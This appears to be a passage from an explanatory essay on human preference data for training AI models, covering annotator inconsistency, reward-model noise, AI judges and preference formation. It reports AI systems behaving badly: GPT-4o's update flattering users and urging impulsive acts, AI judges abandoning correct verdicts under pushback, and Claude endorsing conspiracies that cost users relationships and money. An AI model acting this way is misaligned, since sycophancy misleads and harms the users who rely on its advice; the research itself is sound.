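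In a second dataset, annotators had rated how harmful requests were. For three pairs of requests that the researchers judged equivalent, an annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a version that mentioned maximising the reactor's power output. Maximising output sounds more like a legitimate aim, so the annotator may not have thought the two requests equivalent.

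Leaving out the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. These annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency did not average out. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a better idea of how often people change their minds. Ten people compared the same pairs of replies twice, three days apart, and picked the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

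The formula can handle some inconsistency of this kind. If a person picks her usual favourite with probability p each time, her two choices will match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 68% when p is 80%. The reward model can represent an 80% preference as a score difference of about 1.4, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a pattern can count as a weak preference. But if the other 20% of her choices depend on something like which reply came first, collecting more choices in the same way would repeat the error.

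### Showing annotators the reply they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice-blindness experiments with swapped photographs to comparisons of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies. After ten of the comparisons, Wu asked them to explain their choice on a new page. Six of these pages displayed the chosen reply, but four displayed the one the person had just rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

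Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of the 200 cases (91%). One participant had chosen a reply explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When the page instead showed the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu sees this as evidence that the choices used to train AI systems are unstable in a way that developers' checks miss. But the computer recorded each choice before the swap, while both replies were on the screen, and in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies afterwards. A missed swap suggests that the person was not strongly committed to the choice, remembered it poorly or did not want to object. It does not show that the recorded choice was wrong, or that the person would choose differently if asked again.

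The reasons people gave suggest that many of the choices had some basis. In 69 of the 200 cases, the explanation fitted the reply the person had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 42 cases it fitted the reply on the screen, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. In the remaining 18, the person noticed the swap. Asking people to choose again, as in the three-day follow-up, is a more direct test of whether their choices are reliable.

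### What unreliable choices do to a reward model

Wu also took 160,800 comparisons from a public dataset, reversed some of the recorded choices at random, and trained two small reward models on the altered data. The main measure was the margin, the average difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies in a separate test set. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the margin in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy in predicting the preferred reply fell by less than 1 percentage point when Wu reversed 10% of the choices, and by 4.5 points at 30%.

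Wu warns that developers who check only accuracy would miss the damage. But a smaller margin is what the formula should produce when choices are less reliable. Suppose people prefer A to B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2. If someone reverses 20% of the recorded choices at random, A will win

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

of the comparisons, and the score difference will fall to 1.0. The margin has more than halved, yet A still ranks above B.

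Non-random errors can do much more harm. When Wu reversed the 30% of choices in which the two replies had the closest scores, both reward models lost nearly all their signal. Reversing the 30% with the widest differences did little damage. People also seem least consistent about close pairs, so this result is more concerning than the missed swaps. However, Wu reversed every one of these close choices, while unsure annotators would get only some of them wrong.

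### Scoring replies and comparing them

In the casino experiment, players often chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Judgments of AI replies can conflict in a similar way. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of replies, with each reply rated on its own from 1 to 7. The ratings and comparisons were inconsistent for 59% of the pairs.

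Most of these disagreements were mild. In about 45% of all pairs, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods picked opposite winners in only 14% of all pairs, although that is about a third of the pairs for which both picked a winner. Different people seem to have supplied the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the conflict probably reflects differences in taste. In one example, the people comparing two replies preferred the more informative one and found the other dull, while the people rating them marked the more informative reply down for being dense and not following the instructions.

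The choice of method also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's ratings and another on its comparisons. They used each to pick the best of 64 replies from the same assistant. People then judged the selected replies against those of a rival system. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to the assistant's win rate.

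| How people judged the replies | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By rating them singly | +5.0 | +4.3 |

A developer who used comparisons for both training and testing would see a large improvement that mostly disappears when people rate the replies instead.

AI models used in place of human judges have the same difficulty. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding a distracting feature to one reply, such as an assertive tone, extra length or flattery, changed AI judges' verdicts much more often when they compared replies than when they scored them singly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two AI judges each gave competing replies almost the same average scores, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When asked to compare the replies, the judges still picked winners, and often picked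 a different one when asked again.

Single scores are not necessarily better than comparisons. A judge who gives both replies 8 out of 10 is hard to sway with irrelevant details, but has also missed any small real difference between them. Comparisons can detect such differences, but they also turn near-ties into wins. If developers collect only one choice for each pair, the reward model's training data don't directly distinguish near-ties from clear wins.

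AI judges are also easy to talk out of their choices. Wu asked fifteen models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to compare replies, then calmly told them they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this mistake. But when Wu described the choice correctly and said the other reply was much better, the typical model switched about 91% of the time.

### Flattery and approval

This readiness to agree is called sycophancy, and it matters more when an assistant gives personal advice. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

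For an update to GPT‑4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision. In a post titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

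The formula helps explain how a mild liking for flattery can have such a large effect. Suppose people pick the more flattering of two otherwise equally good replies 55% of the time. The reward model will then score that reply 0.2 points higher. An assistant trained only to maximise its score would give the more flattering reply every time, even though people preferred the other one 45% of the time. In practice, other rewards and limits on training restrain the flattery, as OpenAI's main reward apparently did before the update.

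Experiments confirm that people like being told they are right. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with an AI assistant over eight rounds, randomly assigning each person a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant. People with the sycophantic assistant rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they had been in the right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

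An experiment with 804 people who read about invented conflicts had similar results. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total. It also reports that 11 leading AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

It is harder to say whether the flattery made people worse off. Some participants may have been right about their conflicts, and an apology is not always good for the person who makes it. The experiments also measured what people intended to do, not what they did. A hedonist might count the pleasure of being agreed with as a small benefit. The experiments do show that a rating can rise while the advice becomes less useful as a second opinion, which is often what people want when they ask for advice.

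### Conversations that may weaken users' judgment

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, used AI tools to classify 1.5 million real conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, adopt value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential".

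The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average.

This does not show that the risky replies caused the approval. Conversations with risky replies were more often about relationships and other personal matters, where people may be more grateful for help whatever the assistant says. Also, only some users leave ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that the result could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, and not just a short-term preference that people would later reject.

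They also found small groups of users who had apparently been harmed. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others had come to believe in conspiracies that Claude had endorsed, and had ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most of these people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. A survey about regret would therefore identify the first group but miss most of the second, who might even rate Claude highly for showing them what they believed was the truth.

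Developers now train assistants on material generated from written principles as well as on human ratings, though Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback still plays a central part. In their tests, even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering reply.

### Assistants that help users learn what they want

A record of what a user has said cannot supply a preference she has not yet formed, though an assistant might try to fill such gaps by remembering more about her. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of replies to their own past questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They preferred the personalised reply 39% of the time and the unpersonalised one 42%; the rest were ties. When the researchers told the assistant to use personal information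 whenever it could, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers had selected questions for which the stored facts made a large difference to the reply, so the results may not hold for all questions.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that assistants should help people form such preferences. Their example is someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole. Asking her which depth she wants is useless until she learns that lug depth affects where she can walk safely.

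The researchers divide product features into three kinds, according to what a shopper needs before she can form a preference. She only needs to be asked about a search feature, such as price. She needs to see examples of an experience feature, such as whether a film builds tension slowly, and she needs an explanation of a credence feature, such as the type of fabric.

In a study of 25 people shopping for an imaginary jumper, everyone asked for examples or an explanation of at least one feature. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% after an explanation. A feature's kind could vary from person to person, depending on what they already knew.

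Saracay and colleagues built CoShop, a benchmark that tests assistants with 300 simulated shoppers for clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's purchases or ratings, but at first knows only a few of the features that matter. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation to help the shopper, and then recommends five items. It succeeds only if the target is among the five and the shopper has learned enough to pick it out.

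The highest score among the five AI models tested was 56%, achieved by GPT-5.2 for clothes. The best scores were 46% for films and 20% for books. The models were good at searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but only 28% of the time when it had to rely on conversation. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. Giving two of the models the shopper's past ratings did not help. Replacing one model's item descriptions with complete ones raised its average score from 36% to 46%.

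These models are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better. A more lasting limitation is that CoShop defines every preference by the target item. The simulated shopper has a correct lug depth from the start and only has to become aware of it. This is closer to Plott's discovered preference hypothesis than to constructed preferences, although the researchers describe preferences as constructed. The benchmark therefore cannot detect an assistant that persuades shoppers to want something else. The study of jumpers has a similar gap, because it counted any stated preference as a success and did not check whether the person still held it later.

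### Helping and steering

Two assistants could each teach the boot buyer something true, one that high boots support the ankles and the other that light boots are less tiring on long walks. She might buy high boots after talking to the first or light boots after talking to the second, and be pleased with her choice either way. Her thumbs-up would show that she found the explanation helpful, but not which assistant had served her better.

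Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that AI systems cannot avoid influencing what people want, because any design makes some actions easier than others, and even asking a question can change a person's preferences. They propose that developers aim to govern how AI changes people's preferences over time, instead of trying to satisfy their current ones. They describe preferences as layered, from passing wants and practical goals to a person's identity and values. In their view, preferences should remain coherent as they change, rest on sound beliefs, be protected from manipulation and have the person's endorsement on reflection. The person should also keep the power to act when the future is uncertain.

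These conditions give a developer reason to reject some changes that users approve of. The people who came to believe in conspiracies may have sincerely endorsed their new views, but those views did not rest on sound beliefs. The same condition is a reason to reject an assistant that tells everyone they are in the right.

The conditions are less useful for choosing between the two boot assistants, since both tell the truth and leave the buyer with a preference she can defend. Whoever governs her preferences would also have to decide which changes to encourage, and a company that sells boots has its own reasons to favour the expensive pair. The company could then use Kanwal and Tran's proposal to describe what it was already doing in more respectable terms.

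An assistant could explain both the boots' support and their weight, but it would have to mention one first. The company could randomize the order for each customer to measure how much it affects what people buy, much like the proposed test with two interviewing chatbots. If the effect were large and both groups were equally happy after wearing their boots for a few months, the company could not use customer satisfaction to decide which order to use.
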